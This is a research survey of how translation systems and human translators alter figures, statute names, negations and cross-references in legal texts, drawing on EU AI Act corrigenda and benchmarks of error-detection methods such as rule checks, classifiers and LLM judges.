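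- In a Korean conversation about apples, the price is two units of ten thousand won. The rule concerns the word for "grandmother", and most models gave the price correctly as 20,000 won.

The missing label is only weak evidence that leading models have stopped getting plain numbers wrong, because an example qualifies for the benchmark only if nearly all the systems fail on it at once. Suppose that ten systems each get a certain number wrong 10% of the time, independently of each other. The chance that at least eight of them do so in the same attempt is about 4 in 10 million, so contributors would almost never find such an example, even though a 10% error rate would be disastrous in a regulation. Number errors in strong models may well be rare and scattered, and detecting them requires a different kind of test from one that collects errors many systems share.

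Zouhar and colleagues also put the rules into the translation prompt. The share of examples in which LLMs met every rule rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. When the models wrote their own rules first, the share reached only 12.9%. The models could mostly avoid errors they were warned about, but they were poor at predicting where errors would occur.

### Statute names, case numbers and dates

Swiss federal law exists in German, French and Italian, so a reference to a statute changes with the language. *SwiLTra-Bench* (Niklaus, Merane and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 180,000 aligned translations of Swiss laws, Supreme Court summaries (headnotes) and press releases. Legal experts graded some machine translations out of ten, deducting one point for a statute abbreviation left in the source language, two for a wrong legal term, and four for a critical error, such as a reference to the wrong law.

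Their example of a critical error comes from the German translation of a French headnote that cites Articles 77(2) and 79(2) of the LBI, the Swiss patent act. The German abbreviation is PatG, but the system wrote BEHG, the stock exchange act. The article and paragraph numbers are correct, so a program that compares only digits would find nothing wrong, and a reader would look up two provisions in the wrong law.

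The experts' average scores put a rough upper limit on how common such errors are. The best system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced, averaged 94.6 out of 100 on paragraphs of law and 89.2 on headnotes. A critical error costs 40 points on this scale. If every lost point came from critical errors, they would affect at most about 14% of the paragraphs (5.4/40) and 27% of the headnotes (10.8/40). The real shares are probably much lower, since smaller deductions must account for some of the lost points. Niklaus and colleagues do not break the deductions down by type, so the rate of wrong statutes, dates or figures cannot be calculated from their data. The experts also agreed only moderately with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56 for laws and 0.41 for headnotes, where 1 is full agreement).

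Indian court judgments follow the opposite convention. Singh, Boyshana and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards English–Mizo Legal Machine Translation* that professional translators almost always keep the English abbreviations of statutes, such as IPC for the Indian Penal Code. They also kept the word "section" 98% of the time and "act" 81%, but "conviction" only 5%. Whether the short name of a law should be left untranslated therefore depends on the countries and languages involved.

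On this legal corpus, a fine-tuned NLLB model altered or left out 3.3% of the names, case numbers and dates that it should have copied. This is the closest figure in the six studies to an error rate for such items in legal text. Singh and colleagues do not count the three kinds separately, so readers cannot tell from their figures how often a date changed. They also exclude any date in which the human translator wrote the month in Mizo.

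In one case, the system turned "P.W.1", the court's label for a prosecution witness, into a Mizo phrase for the witness. The translation kept the number 1, but a reader who searches the English case file for the phrase will not find the testimony. The system also left some sentences in English. These sentences contain every number and name in the correct form, so they would pass any check that only looks for copied strings.

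### A pension letter and privacy policies

The only direct result on figures comes from the Dutch pension sector. Radunovic (2026), in *A Two-Track Evaluation of LLM and NMT Translation for Regulated Pension Communication*, had nine systems, including DeepL, Google Translate, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, translate a letter about a change in pension rights into seven languages. A program compared the figures in each translation with those in a professional one. Every system had an F1 score of 1 in every language, meaning that no figure was missing or extra.

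The result is encouraging, but the letter has only 197 words in five paragraphs, and each system translated it once. The check may also miss some errors. Radunovic checked acronyms by comparing the set in the translation with the set in the reference. If the check on figures worked the same way, a translation that swapped two amounts within a paragraph would still score 1.

The average score on the acronym check was 1.00 for Turkish, Spanish and Polish, but 0.41 for Ukrainian. The program recognises only capital letters of the Latin alphabet, so it does not count acronyms that a system or the professional translator wrote in Cyrillic. The low score may therefore come from the check rather than the translations.

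In a separate part of the study, 13 native speakers, between one and three per language, compared GPT-4 and Microsoft's Azure Translator on six excerpts from letters and web pages. Several of their comments concern names, codes and dates:

- GPT-4 translated parts of web addresses into Spanish, which would probably break the links.
- Azure was inconsistent in Spanish about the acronym UWV, the Dutch agency that handles disability benefits.
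- In Polish, GPT-4 mishandled "PROEFDRUK", a mark for a proof copy that had remained in the letter template.
- Arabic runs from right to left, and an evaluator warned that numbers and identifiers could appear in the wrong order.
- Azure made mistakes with tenses in Ukrainian that affected when something had happened or was due.

A program that compares digits would miss the last two problems, because a phone number can be correct in the file and wrong on the screen, and a correct date with the wrong tense can turn a future obligation into a past event. Radunovic did not count how often any of these problems occurred.

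Privacy policies contain fewer figures, but some matter, such as how long a company keeps personal data. In *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits*, Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) used eTranslation, the European Commission's translation service, to translate two collections of English policies into the other official EU languages. A lawyer then read the French, German and Croatian translations of five policies, 15 in all, and sorted the problems by how much they could change the meaning.

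The few critical problems were mostly fragments left in English in the German and Croatian versions. They probably arose because the service accepts only about 2,500 characters at a time, so the researchers had to split each policy and rejoin the pieces. A program found the fragments and resubmitted them for translation, and the lawyer confirmed that this fixed the problem. Less serious problems included missing section titles, which can leave a cross-reference without a target.

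Moran and colleagues do not mention any altered figures or dates. But the lawyer was checking meaning, legal terms and clarity, and the paper does not describe a comparison of figures, so a wrong digit could have gone unnoticed.

### No rate per document

None of the six studies reports how many quantities change when a system translates a whole regulation, and no other study appears to do so either. The nearest substitutes are rates for single items:

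| Kind of item | Share wrong, per cent | Wrong items in a document with 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Figures in the Dutch letter | 0 | 0 |
| Large amounts, Chinese into English, best 2024 model | 1.1 | 2 |
| Copied names, case numbers and dates, English into Mizo | 3.3 | 7 |
| Large amounts, English into Chinese, best 2024 model | 5.1 | 10 |

The rows on large amounts come from tests by Tang and colleagues. The available figures are consistent with anywhere from zero to about ten errors in a document with 200 items. Weaker models did much worse on large amounts.

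Even the zero in the first row is compatible with frequent errors, because it rests on 63 translations of one 197-word letter. If these were independent trials, the true share of such letters with a wrong figure could be as high as 4.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate per 197 words, a 10,000-word regulation would have about a 91% chance of containing at least one wrong figure. The uncertainty is larger still because the trials were not independent, since all the systems translated the same few figures.

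Averaging the rows would not give a better estimate because they count different things: figures that only need copying, amounts that need conversion, and names. The systems range from a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to commercial models of 2025. The Mizo sentences came from a test set that deliberately includes many statute names and abbreviations, and the Dutch letter was chosen partly because it was short. Some checks are also stricter than others.

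Directly measuring how well translation preserves numbers and names would mean listing every quantity, date and reference in complete regulations and having people check each one in the translation. EU law seems well suited to this because it has official versions in up to 24 languages, but translation systems may have learned from those same texts. Moran and colleagues compared eTranslation with GPT-4o on 77 EU documents about data protection. On the COMET quality metric, eTranslation scored between 0.86 and 0.96 depending on the language, and GPT-4o between 0.49 and 0.81. The two were about equal on general sentences from outside EU law. Moran and colleagues suspect that eTranslation did better on the EU documents because its training data came from the same institutions.

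Testing on regulations published after a system's training would avoid this problem. Testers would still need a reliable translation to compare against, and official translations sometimes contain wrong figures.

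## Wrong figures in official EU law texts, 2020 to 2026

Every official language version of an EU regulation is law. Professional translators write these versions, and lawyer-linguists revise them before publication. Some errors still get through, and when somebody notices one that matters, the EU publishes a corrigendum with the faulty passage and its replacement. Corrigenda therefore give a human baseline for the machine error rates in the tests above, although they include only the errors that somebody found.

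The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, provides examples of such errors. It fills 144 pages of the Official Journal and contains many thresholds, deadlines and cross-references. Between September 2025 and April 2026, the Council of the European Union, which adopts most EU laws together with the European Parliament, circulated four notices with 45 corrections to 11 language versions. Member states get three to eight days to comment on a notice before the corrections go to the Official Journal. The largest notice, *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (Council of the European Union, 2025), is dated 17 September 2025 and covers nine languages.

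Most of the 45 corrections replace a term or repair the grammar. For example, all eleven Hungarian corrections replace the phrase for "unexpected event" with the word for "incident". Fourteen of the 45 change a figure, a cross-reference, the numbering, a negation or the parties that a rule covers. The table lists these fourteen in English translation.

| Version | Provision | As published in 2024 | As corrected |
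|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | Article 51(2), computing threshold | 10^25 | "1025" in the stored text |
| Slovak, Swedish | Article 51(2), computing threshold | "1025" in the stored text | "1025" in the stored text |
| Spanish | Article 111(1) and (2) | Article 113, numbered paragraph 3 | Article 113, third paragraph |
| Spanish | Annex X, points 3 and 4 | A stray "a)" before the text | No letter |
| Dutch | Article 73 | Two paragraphs numbered 11 | Paragraphs 10 and 11 |
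| Czech | Article 19(1) | Users keep the logs | Providers keep the logs |
| German | Recital 177, Article 111(2) | Deployers | Operators |
| Swedish | Article 3(3), "provider" | A body that has an AI system | A body that has an AI system developed for it |
| German | Article 3(40) | If it is an ancillary feature | If it is not an ancillary feature |
| Dutch | Recital 19 | Online spaces are included | Online spaces are not included |

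### A threshold without its exponent

Article 51(2) concerns general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Its provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

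The September notice corrects this threshold in the Irish, Slovak and Swedish versions. In the notice's stored text (the characters a computer reads from the file), the Irish "10^25" becomes "1025". The Slovak and Swedish passages have "1025" both before and after the correction, so the notice seems to change nothing there.

The likely explanation is the way software extracts text from a PDF. The file records each character's position and size. Programs that convert it to plain text usually keep the characters and their order but drop their size and vertical position, so a 10 followed by a small raised 25 becomes 1025.

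The corrected Irish text almost certainly has a raised 25 in print, since otherwise the Council would have replaced a correct number with a wrong one. In Slovak and Swedish, the printed law probably had "1025" in ordinary digits, and the correction raised the last two. The correction changes no characters, so it must change how they look, but it could instead have fixed another typographical fault, such as a badly placed exponent. The stored text does not show which fault occurred, because it has "1025" even where the law is right. The English threshold also appears as "greater than 1025" in plain text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, a web copy of the Act.

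The two numbers differ by about 22 orders of magnitude:

10^25 / 1025 ≈ 9.8 × 10^21

A threshold of 1,025 operations would make every general-purpose model count as a systemic risk, since multiplying two ten-by-ten tables of numbers already takes 1,900 (ten multiplications and nine additions for each of the 100 results). If the inference is right, the Slovak and Swedish texts contained this threshold when the rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, more than six weeks before the notice.

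A lawyer who knows the subject is unlikely to believe a threshold of 1,025 operations, but software can pass on this error even where the printed law is correct. A translation system that receives 10^25 as the plain text "1025" and copies it faithfully gives a threshold 22 orders of magnitude too low. A program that compares the numbers in source and translation will find that they match. If the system instead writes 10^25 because it learned the real threshold in training, the program will report an error in a correct translation. Search tools and compliance programs that read the same plain text will also store the wrong threshold.

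The caret in the first Irish version, "10^25", is unusual in a printed law, but it is preserved when software extracts the text. The Commission's website also uses it for the same threshold. The Irish correction probably made the law look better in print but easier for software to misread. Converting raised digits to caret notation before translation would avoid the problem.

Footnote marks can add digits to a number. In the stored Swedish text of a 2026 amendment to the AI Act (Council of the European Union, 2026), the Act's number, 2024/1689, appears as "2024/16895" because the mark for footnote 5 is joined to the end. The English web version puts its footnote numbers in brackets, so the Act's number stays intact.

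### References and duties

The Spanish version of the AI Act cited the wrong kind of paragraph. Article 111, which covers AI systems already on the market, refers to the date from which the Act's prohibitions apply, and the Spanish text cited "apartado 3" of Article 113 for that date. In Spanish EU law, "apartado" means a numbered paragraph and "párrafo" an unnumbered one, and Article 113 has no numbered paragraphs. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrección de errores del Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689*, published on 9 October 2025, changes the reference to "párrafo tercero", the third paragraph.

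The Spanish correction also replaces a digit with a spelled-out number. The German version of Article 111(2) has "Absatz 3" both before and after its own correction, so a program that compares digits across the two languages would accept the faulty Spanish text, which contains a 3, and flag the corrected one. The Spanish corrigendum leaves a small error in Article 50(4), where its corrected wording keeps a doubled word from the original ("para para").

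In the Dutch text, the last two paragraphs of Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, were both numbered 11, according to a notice of 17 April 2026 from the Council of the European Union. A reference to Article 73(10) therefore matched no paragraph, and a reference to Article 73(11) matched two, one on medical devices and one on what national authorities must tell the Commission. A translator who copies the numbers exactly repeats the error in the next language.

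Mistranslating the name of a party can move a legal duty without changing any number. Under Article 19(1), the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that develops it or has it developed, must keep the automatic event logs under its control. The Czech version gave this duty to "uživatelé" (users). The sentence was grammatical and correctly cited Article 12(1), so a Czech reader had little reason to doubt it. The correction notice in the Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2026) is dated 16 March 2026, 20 months after publication.

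The German version had a similar error in Article 111(2), which decides when the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before a certain date. It used "Betreiber", the German Act's word for deployers (organisations that use an AI system), instead of "Akteure", or operators, a wider group that includes providers and importers. Read literally, the published sentence covered deployers but not the companies that make the systems. A glossary check could catch this error, since the Act defines both words.

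The Swedish definition of a provider included a body that "has" an AI system and puts it on the market, instead of a body that has one developed and puts it on the market. The English phrase "has an AI system … developed" is easy to misread this way, but the notice does not explain the error.

### Lost negations

One of the most serious errors was a missing "nicht" (not) in the German text of Article 3(40) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The article defines a biometric categorisation system as one that assigns people to categories on the basis of their biometric data, such as facial features, unless the system is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. Without "nicht", the German definition covered only the systems that the law exempts. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Berichtigung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) adds the word.

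The Dutch version omitted the word "niet" ("not") from recital 19, which explains what counts as a publicly accessible space. It therefore stated that online spaces fall within the scope because they are not physical spaces. The Council of the European Union circulated the correction in December 2025. An attentive reader might notice that the reason contradicts the conclusion. The error in the German definition creates no such contradiction, so a reader would need another language version to find it.

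Comparing numbers cannot detect these errors, because the passages contain the same figures before and after. Comparing names does not help much either, because the German definition names no party and the words around the missing "nicht" are correct. Checking negations would require comparing meanings, since languages express the same exception with "not", "unless" or "except".

### Errors in other EU laws

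Errors of these kinds also occur outside the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of digital products, applies one set of duties even to products that reached the market before 11 December 2027. The French version had the right date but omitted the word "avant" (before), so it covered only products placed on the market on that day. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Rectificatif au règlement (UE) 2024/2847* (2025) restores the word. Because the error was in the comparator, a program that extracts dates would not detect it.

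The English version of the same regulation also contained an error. An exemption from fines referred to paragraphs 3 to 9 of Article 64, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) changes this to paragraphs 2 to 9. An accurate translation of the English text would have reproduced the error.

Errors also occur in identifiers. The Polish version of a European Commission decision on toy safety gave the number of a technical standard as 71-3:2019+A2:2024. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Sprostowanie do decyzji wykonawczej Komisji (UE) 2025/2519* (2026) adds the missing prefix "EN", which marks a European standard. Every digit was correct, but a search for the standard's exact name would have failed.

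Some errors in EU legal texts require a new regulation rather than a corrigendum. The Swedish version of a 2013 regulation on small farm subsidies contained an error in the period over which one business may receive them. The EU corrected it by adopting a new regulation, according to which the error affected the content of the provision (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025).

### How institutions decide what to correct

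*Facing Translation Errors at International Organizations* (Prieto Ramos, 2020) compares corrections to French and Spanish translations from 2005, 2010 and 2015 at the EU, the United Nations and the World Trade Organization. It also describes the rules for making these corrections.

The Commission's language service may correct a translation on its own if the original version is right, the error is easy to recognise or clearly serious when compared with the original, and the substance of the whole text stays the same. It may not if the error reverses the act's overall conclusion, for example if a translation says state aid is authorised when it is not. Errors of substance require a new act, which goes through much the same procedure as the faulty one. In the Council and the Parliament, lawyer-linguists handle corrections. Under the Council's manual, they should not issue a corrigendum for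 unimportant typing or language errors.

These rules affect what a count of corrigenda measures. Prieto Ramos found that small formal errors can distort meaning as badly as reworded passages, and that harmless ones rarely lead to a corrigendum of their own. Corrigenda therefore leave out most harmless slips, while automatic tests of translation systems count every wrong character. Corrigenda also leave out serious errors that nobody has found.

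The number of corrigenda to EU laws grew over the period Prieto Ramos studied, but this does not show that translators became less careful. The EU had 10 language versions of its texts in 1995, 20 in 2004 and 23 in 2007, so each new law had more chances for error. Prieto Ramos names time pressure and weak quality control as general reasons why institutions miss errors, which the study links to outsourcing and overreliance on machine translation. None of the AI Act notices gives a cause, so they are not evidence that software made these mistakes.

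EU corrigenda are much more useful for research than the corrected documents that the United Nations often reissues in full, because corrigenda give both wordings. A reissued UN document replaces the old one, with a note about "technical reasons" but no list of changes. In one case, the French text of a 2005 report had omitted "not" from a sentence about items that are not marked as the rules require. Prieto Ramos could identify the change only by comparing the new text with a stored copy of the old one.

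The AI Act corrections allow a rough estimate of the human error rate. The Act has 23 versions besides English, and the four notices contain 14 corrections of the relevant kinds, or about 0.6 per version. Only three concern the computing threshold, which was correct in the Irish version. The Act contains far more than 200 figures, dates and references, so the human rate is well under 0.6 per 200 items, while the machine results above suggest between zero and about ten. Professional translation with legal review therefore probably makes fewer such errors than most systems in those tests. The comparison is loose because the human figure includes only known errors and the machine tests used other texts and mostly older models.

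### Which version counts

All official versions of an EU law have equal standing, so a court does not simply follow the English version or the majority. In *CILFIT* (1982), the EU Court of Justice held that interpreting a provision involves comparing its language versions. When the versions disagree, the Court looks at the purpose and general scheme of the rules, as it held in *Bouchereau* (1977).

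Under this approach, a court would almost certainly read the Swedish threshold as 10^25, because other versions have that number and a threshold of 1,025 operations makes no sense in a rule meant for the most powerful models. It would probably also follow the other versions on the German definition of biometric categorisation, since the missing word turns an exemption into the rule. A company that has followed its own language version in good faith is in a harder position, because it cannot safely rely on a single version, although most companies will read only one. Prieto Ramos notes that the problem is especially delicate when a corrigendum retroactively changes the meaning of a law.

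Choosing the reading that most language versions share is a poor substitute for interpreting the text. A European Commission correcting act lists 14 language versions of a banking regulation, including Czech and Estonian, that contained an error in the same definition. A program that compared all 24 versions and took the most common reading could have picked the wrong one. Translators often work from the same source text and terminology, so their errors are not independent.

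EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, also offers consolidated versions, which are easier to use because they merge a law with its later amendments and corrections. However, the Swedish consolidated AI Act, *Europaparlamentets och rådets förordning (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), carries a notice that it has no legal effect and that the authentic texts are those in the Official Journal. The authentic text of 2024 still contains the errors, so readers who rely on it must apply the corrigenda separately.

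A corrigendum to the AI Act shows how the 2024 text should have read, but later law may have replaced that text. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the Act in July 2026. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which follows the consolidated version of 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25 and marks no amendment to the article. However, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the new regulation postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems, so the dates for those systems in the 2025 corrigendum should not be treated as current.

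The same caution applies to the threshold itself, since Article 51(3) requires the Commission to change it when technical progress makes a change necessary. A translation system that restores "10^25" from memory is right in 2026 but would be wrong after such a change.

### Corrected errors that remain in AI training data

Official corrections do not always reach the copies of EU law that people and programs use. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched for corrected errors in EurlexResources, a public collection of EU legal texts for training language models. The study covered acts published up to the end of 2021 and used corrigenda that change only the French, Italian or English version. In 2,082 cases, a search could distinguish the faulty wording from the corrected wording. The collection contained the faulty wording in 1,989 of these cases (95.5%).

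The percentage describes known errors and doesn't measure how much of EU law is wrong. These errors appear in the collection because it stores acts as first published, and Gracia found no corrigendum among the 337,204 documents checked. The result depends on a search rule that failed its first check, getting 24 of 30 cases right. Gracia then changed the rule, and it got all 30 new cases right.

Many of the surviving errors matter. In a random sample of 100, 46 corrections changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a provision. Scope is the most debatable of these classes, and without it 20 remain. Of the 46, 21 came from acts that were still in force in October 2026. Two examples show the size of the differences:

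- The French version of a 2002 directive on the working time of road transport workers required companies to keep records for at least one year. The corrected text requires two.
- The Italian version of a 2014 directive on company reporting applied to companies with an average of 500 employees. The corrected text applies to those with more than 500, so almost no company met the published condition exactly.

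The errors have also spread beyond official sites. Gracia searched a large collection of French and Italian web pages for 1,764 corrected errors and found at least 124 of them, or 7%, still in circulation. For 113 of the 124, the confirmed copy was on a website outside the EU institutions.

Translation tests that take their reference translations from such collections contain the same errors. If the French directive were the reference, a system that correctly wrote "at least two years" would be marked wrong on the number. Systems trained on EU texts, probably including the Commission's eTranslation, may also have learned from sentence pairs whose figures don't match, though nobody appears to have measured this.

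Gracia also asked five open models, from Mistral 7B to Qwen3 235B, a question about each of 59 serious corrections, without giving them any documents. 57% of the answers gave neither the faulty nor the corrected version. Of the answers that gave one of the two, 45% gave the faulty version. Only one of the 295 answers said that the model did not know. Gracia then showed the models both passages, in both orders, and asked which one applies.

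| What the model saw | Share of answers that chose the corrected text, per cent |
|---|---|
| The two passages alone | 53.4 |
| The passages, the name of the act and the location | 53.4 |
| The same, with each passage labelled as original or corrigendum and dated | 92.9 |

The 53.4% is close to chance, with a confidence interval of 49.5% to 57.2%. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second, and chose the same text in both orders for only 44 of 236 pairs. When the passages were labelled, these models picked the corrected text in 99% to 100% of cases, and Mistral 7B did so in 65%. The labelled test was easy because the prompt stated which passage came from a corrigendum. It still suggests that translators could, as a simple precaution, include the corrigendum and its date in the prompt with the original text. Gracia tested only the choice between two passages, not whether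 a model would then translate the corrected figure.

The study does not show that the models learned the errors from these collections. Gracia expected a legal model trained on the texts to prefer the faulty wording more often than the general model it was built from, but the legal model preferred it 53.0% of the time and the general model 54.6%. The study also had no comparison group of passages that never needed correction, so the 45% may partly reflect how poorly models recall the details of any law. None of the five models is a leading model of late 2026, and products that look up current law might do better.

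The severity figures have two further limits. First, one AI model, Claude, did all the readings and classifications, and the main check was further readings by the same model. ChatGPT and Gemini, which could see Claude's classifications, did a review originally planned for a lawyer, and the only human reviewer was a law student who checked the examples and six model answers. Second, Gracia co-founded Loxyn, which develops the measurement tool used in the study and sells into the market for company knowledge software, and so has a commercial interest in showing that outdated texts are a problem. However, Gracia registered the methods in advance, reported the failed checks and predictions, and published the data. A lawyer could test the figure of 46 directly by rechecking the 100 sampled corrections, which would take a few days.

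## Detecting altered numbers and names, 2021 to 2026

Software can help find altered numbers and names by comparing each segment of a translation (usually a sentence) with its source and flagging the ones a person should read. Between 2021 and 2026 researchers tested rules, classifiers, LLMs and translation back into the source language for this purpose. Each method misses some kinds of error and flags some correct translations.

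### Comparing numbers by rule

The simplest check needs no AI model. Wang and colleagues suggested it in 2021, and it has four steps:

1. Extract every number from the source and the translation, including numbers in words, together with its unit.
2. Normalise each one to a value and a unit, using the conventions of its language. English "1,500.5 kWh" and German "1.500,5 kWh" both become 1500.5 and kWh.
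3. Match each item in the source with an equal item in the translation and cross both out.
4. Flag whatever is left over.

If the German text has 1.050,5 kWh and the corresponding figure in the other text has a different value, the program leaves both unmatched. Most of the work is in writing rules for every language's separators, dates, number words and large units. If a rule is missing, the program flags correct translations. Product codes need an exact comparison instead, and names need a glossary.

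The check also ignores what each number refers to. Article 73 of the AI Act, in its 2024 text, sets three different deadlines for reporting serious incidents. If a translated summary put all three in one sentence and swapped two of them, the check would not detect the error.

| Event | Deadline in the Act | Faulty translation (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days | 15 days |
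| Widespread infringement | 2 days | 10 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 2 days |

The program finds 15, 2 and 10 days in both texts, so it flags nothing. A company that follows the translation could report a widespread infringement eight days late. Comparing the numbers in order would catch the swap, but it would also flag every correct translation that reorders the clauses. Comparing smaller segments works better. Each deadline has its own paragraph in the Act, so comparing paragraph by paragraph would find both errors.

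Rules that compare figures also miss errors outside the numbers, such as replacing "possibly" with "with certainty", which is a critical error according to Specia.

### Classifiers trained on critical errors

WMT's 2021 competition on critical errors, the *Shared Task*, tested classifiers, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules. Its English–German data has 8,000 training pairs, 2,240 of them with a critical error, and another 1,000 pairs for development, according to *How Small Can You Go* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025).

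A program that never found an error would be right on 72% of these training pairs, so accuracy is a poor measure. The organisers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which counts all four possible outcomes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of bad translations the system flags, and FN is the number it misses. FP is the number of good translations it flags, and TN is the number it leaves alone. A perfect system scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.

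The best English–German result was 0.55, according to *INVAR-Agri*. If 280 of 1,000 sentences contain a critical error, a system that finds 190 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 720 scores 0.55. It misses almost a third of the errors, and almost a third of its flags are false.

WMT ran a similar task in 2022, with text from another domain and different annotations. Entrants could train on the labelled errors or enter the "constrained" setting, which did not allow this. *CometKiwi* (2022) describes a constrained entry built to test whether a model trained on ordinary quality ratings would also detect critical errors.

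The organisers' baselines suggest that a general quality score detects few of these errors, in line with the earlier tests of COMET, and that training on the right kind of error helps greatly. The English–German development set has 17,280 pairs, of which 951 contain an error, and each baseline flagged 951 pairs (5.5%). The constrained baseline, which gives a general quality score, had an MCC of 0.11, or about 149 correct flags, compared with about 52 for random flagging. The baseline trained on labelled errors had an MCC of 0.89, or about 856 correct flags. The 0.89 does not show progress over the 0.55 from 2021, because the two sets contain different errors.

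### Language models as detectors

Chopra and colleagues tested LLMs on both WMT sets and on SynCED-EnDe 2025, a balanced set that combines artificial errors with manual checks. Each prompt contained an English sentence and its German translation, and the only allowed answers were "ERR" and "NOT". They also fine-tuned three of the models on about 171,500 pairs from the three sets. The table gives MCC scores on the development data. XLM-R is an older kind of classifier that cannot generate text.

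| Model | WMT 2021 | WMT 2022 | SynCED-EnDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-large, trained | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompt only | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt only | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

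The paper's table only partly supports its conclusion that LLMs outperform the older classifiers. On both WMT sets, XLM-R beat every LLM that was prompted but not fine-tuned, including versions with examples in the prompt or a vote among three answers. Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini was the only model to beat XLM-R on all three sets.

The 2021 set is still the hardest, which Chopra and colleagues attribute to subtler changes of meaning. The best score, 0.51, is no higher than the 0.55 of 2021, though the comparison is loose because the test data differ. The models tested are well behind those of late 2026, and they had to answer in one word, which left them little room to compare numbers one by one. A current model that could list the numbers first might do much better.

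Small models would let a law firm or a hospital check confidential translations without sending them to an outside company. In the 2025 study, Chopra and colleagues tested five models with between 350 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Google's Gemma 3 1B took about 0.4 seconds per sentence on a laptop. After fine-tuning, the two best models scored 0.38 and 0.39 on the 2021 set. The smallest models often missed wrong names and numbers, so they are a poor choice for checking translated regulations.

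That study's headline scores for Gemma on SynCED-EnDe cannot both be right. It reports an MCC of 0.77 and an F1 score of 0.98 for errors (F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct). The set has 500 good and 500 bad translations, so an F1 of 0.98 means only about 20 mistakes, which would give an MCC of about 0.96.

### Judges that mark the error

If an LLM judge gives only a yes-or-no answer, the reviewer has to search the segment for the error. The judge can instead mark the error span, the exact part of the translation that is wrong. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* compared such marks with those of professional linguists. The texts were test questions for AI models, which DeepL had translated from English into 20 languages. In each of nine languages, one linguist marked the errors in 25 questions, making 225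 questions in total.

Two marks matched if they overlapped by at least 80% of the shorter one's length. In one German example, the linguist marked 60 characters and the other mark covered 40, of which 34 were also in the linguist's. The overlap was 85% of the shorter mark, so the two matched.

| Judge | Share of linguists' spans found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.32 | 0.28 |
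| Mistral Large | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.08 | 0.13 |

GPT-5.2 was clearly the best, with F1 ranging from 0.34 for French to 0.78 for Slovene. It still missed more than half of the linguists' spans, and it marked an average of 3.2 spans per question while the linguists marked six. It scored 0.95 on detecting whether a question contained any error at all, but nearly every question probably did, so a judge that always answered yes would also have scored well.

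Some of the disagreement is only about where an error begins and ends. In a separate test with one planted error per sentence, Mistral Large's F1 for errors of meaning rose from 0.34 to 0.60 when its mark could extend up to three tokens beyond the error on either side. These boundaries hardly matter for a wrong figure, since a reviewer will find it either way. With only one linguist per language, agreement between linguists is unknown. The labels had no category for numbers, so the scores do not measure how often the judges noticed a wrong figure.

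The examples do show which errors a rule check would catch. In the Danish law question that turned 200 acres into 200 hectares, a program that compared only digits would find 200 on both sides, but one that also compared units would flag the hectares. Other cases are harder for rules:

- A Romanian maths problem priced almonds and walnuts per kilogram instead of per pound. The English says "a pound of almonds", so the only digits are the prices, and these were correct.
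- A French history question dated 600 to 1450 C.E. to the years before the common era, with both numbers intact.
- In a Slovene question about morality, two different answers became identical.

To measure how much such errors lower test scores, the researchers also gave the translated questions to eight models and compared the results with the same models' answers in English. Across 4,993 answers, the chance of a correct answer was 6 to 8 points lower, depending on the judge, when the translation had at least one marked error. Among questions that the model had solved in English, it was 6 to 11 points lower. GPT-5.2 marked errors in the translations behind 63% of the answers, which implies an overall loss of about 4 points. The researchers accounted for flaws in the English originals, but these are still correlations, since errors may cluster in questions that are hard for other reasons.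 The ranking of the models barely changed, so a company that only compared models would not notice the problem.

In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) audited the full test collection, counting an error when at least two of three LLM judges flagged one. They found errors of meaning in roughly 150 to 320 of every 1,000 translated questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test that includes law. The three judges were Mistral Large, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout, which had the lowest agreement with the linguists, so these rates are rough. A firmer result is that 327 of the 10,042 questions in another test had at least one translation with empty answer options, which a program can find without judging any language.

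### Translating back

A reader who doesn't know the target language can have the translation translated back and compare the result with the original. In a study that *INVAR-Agri* cites, physicians noticed a serious error in the instructions for a risky medicine more often with back-translation than with quality estimation. In another study it cites, back-translation made 52 users more confident in their translations without improving the translations.

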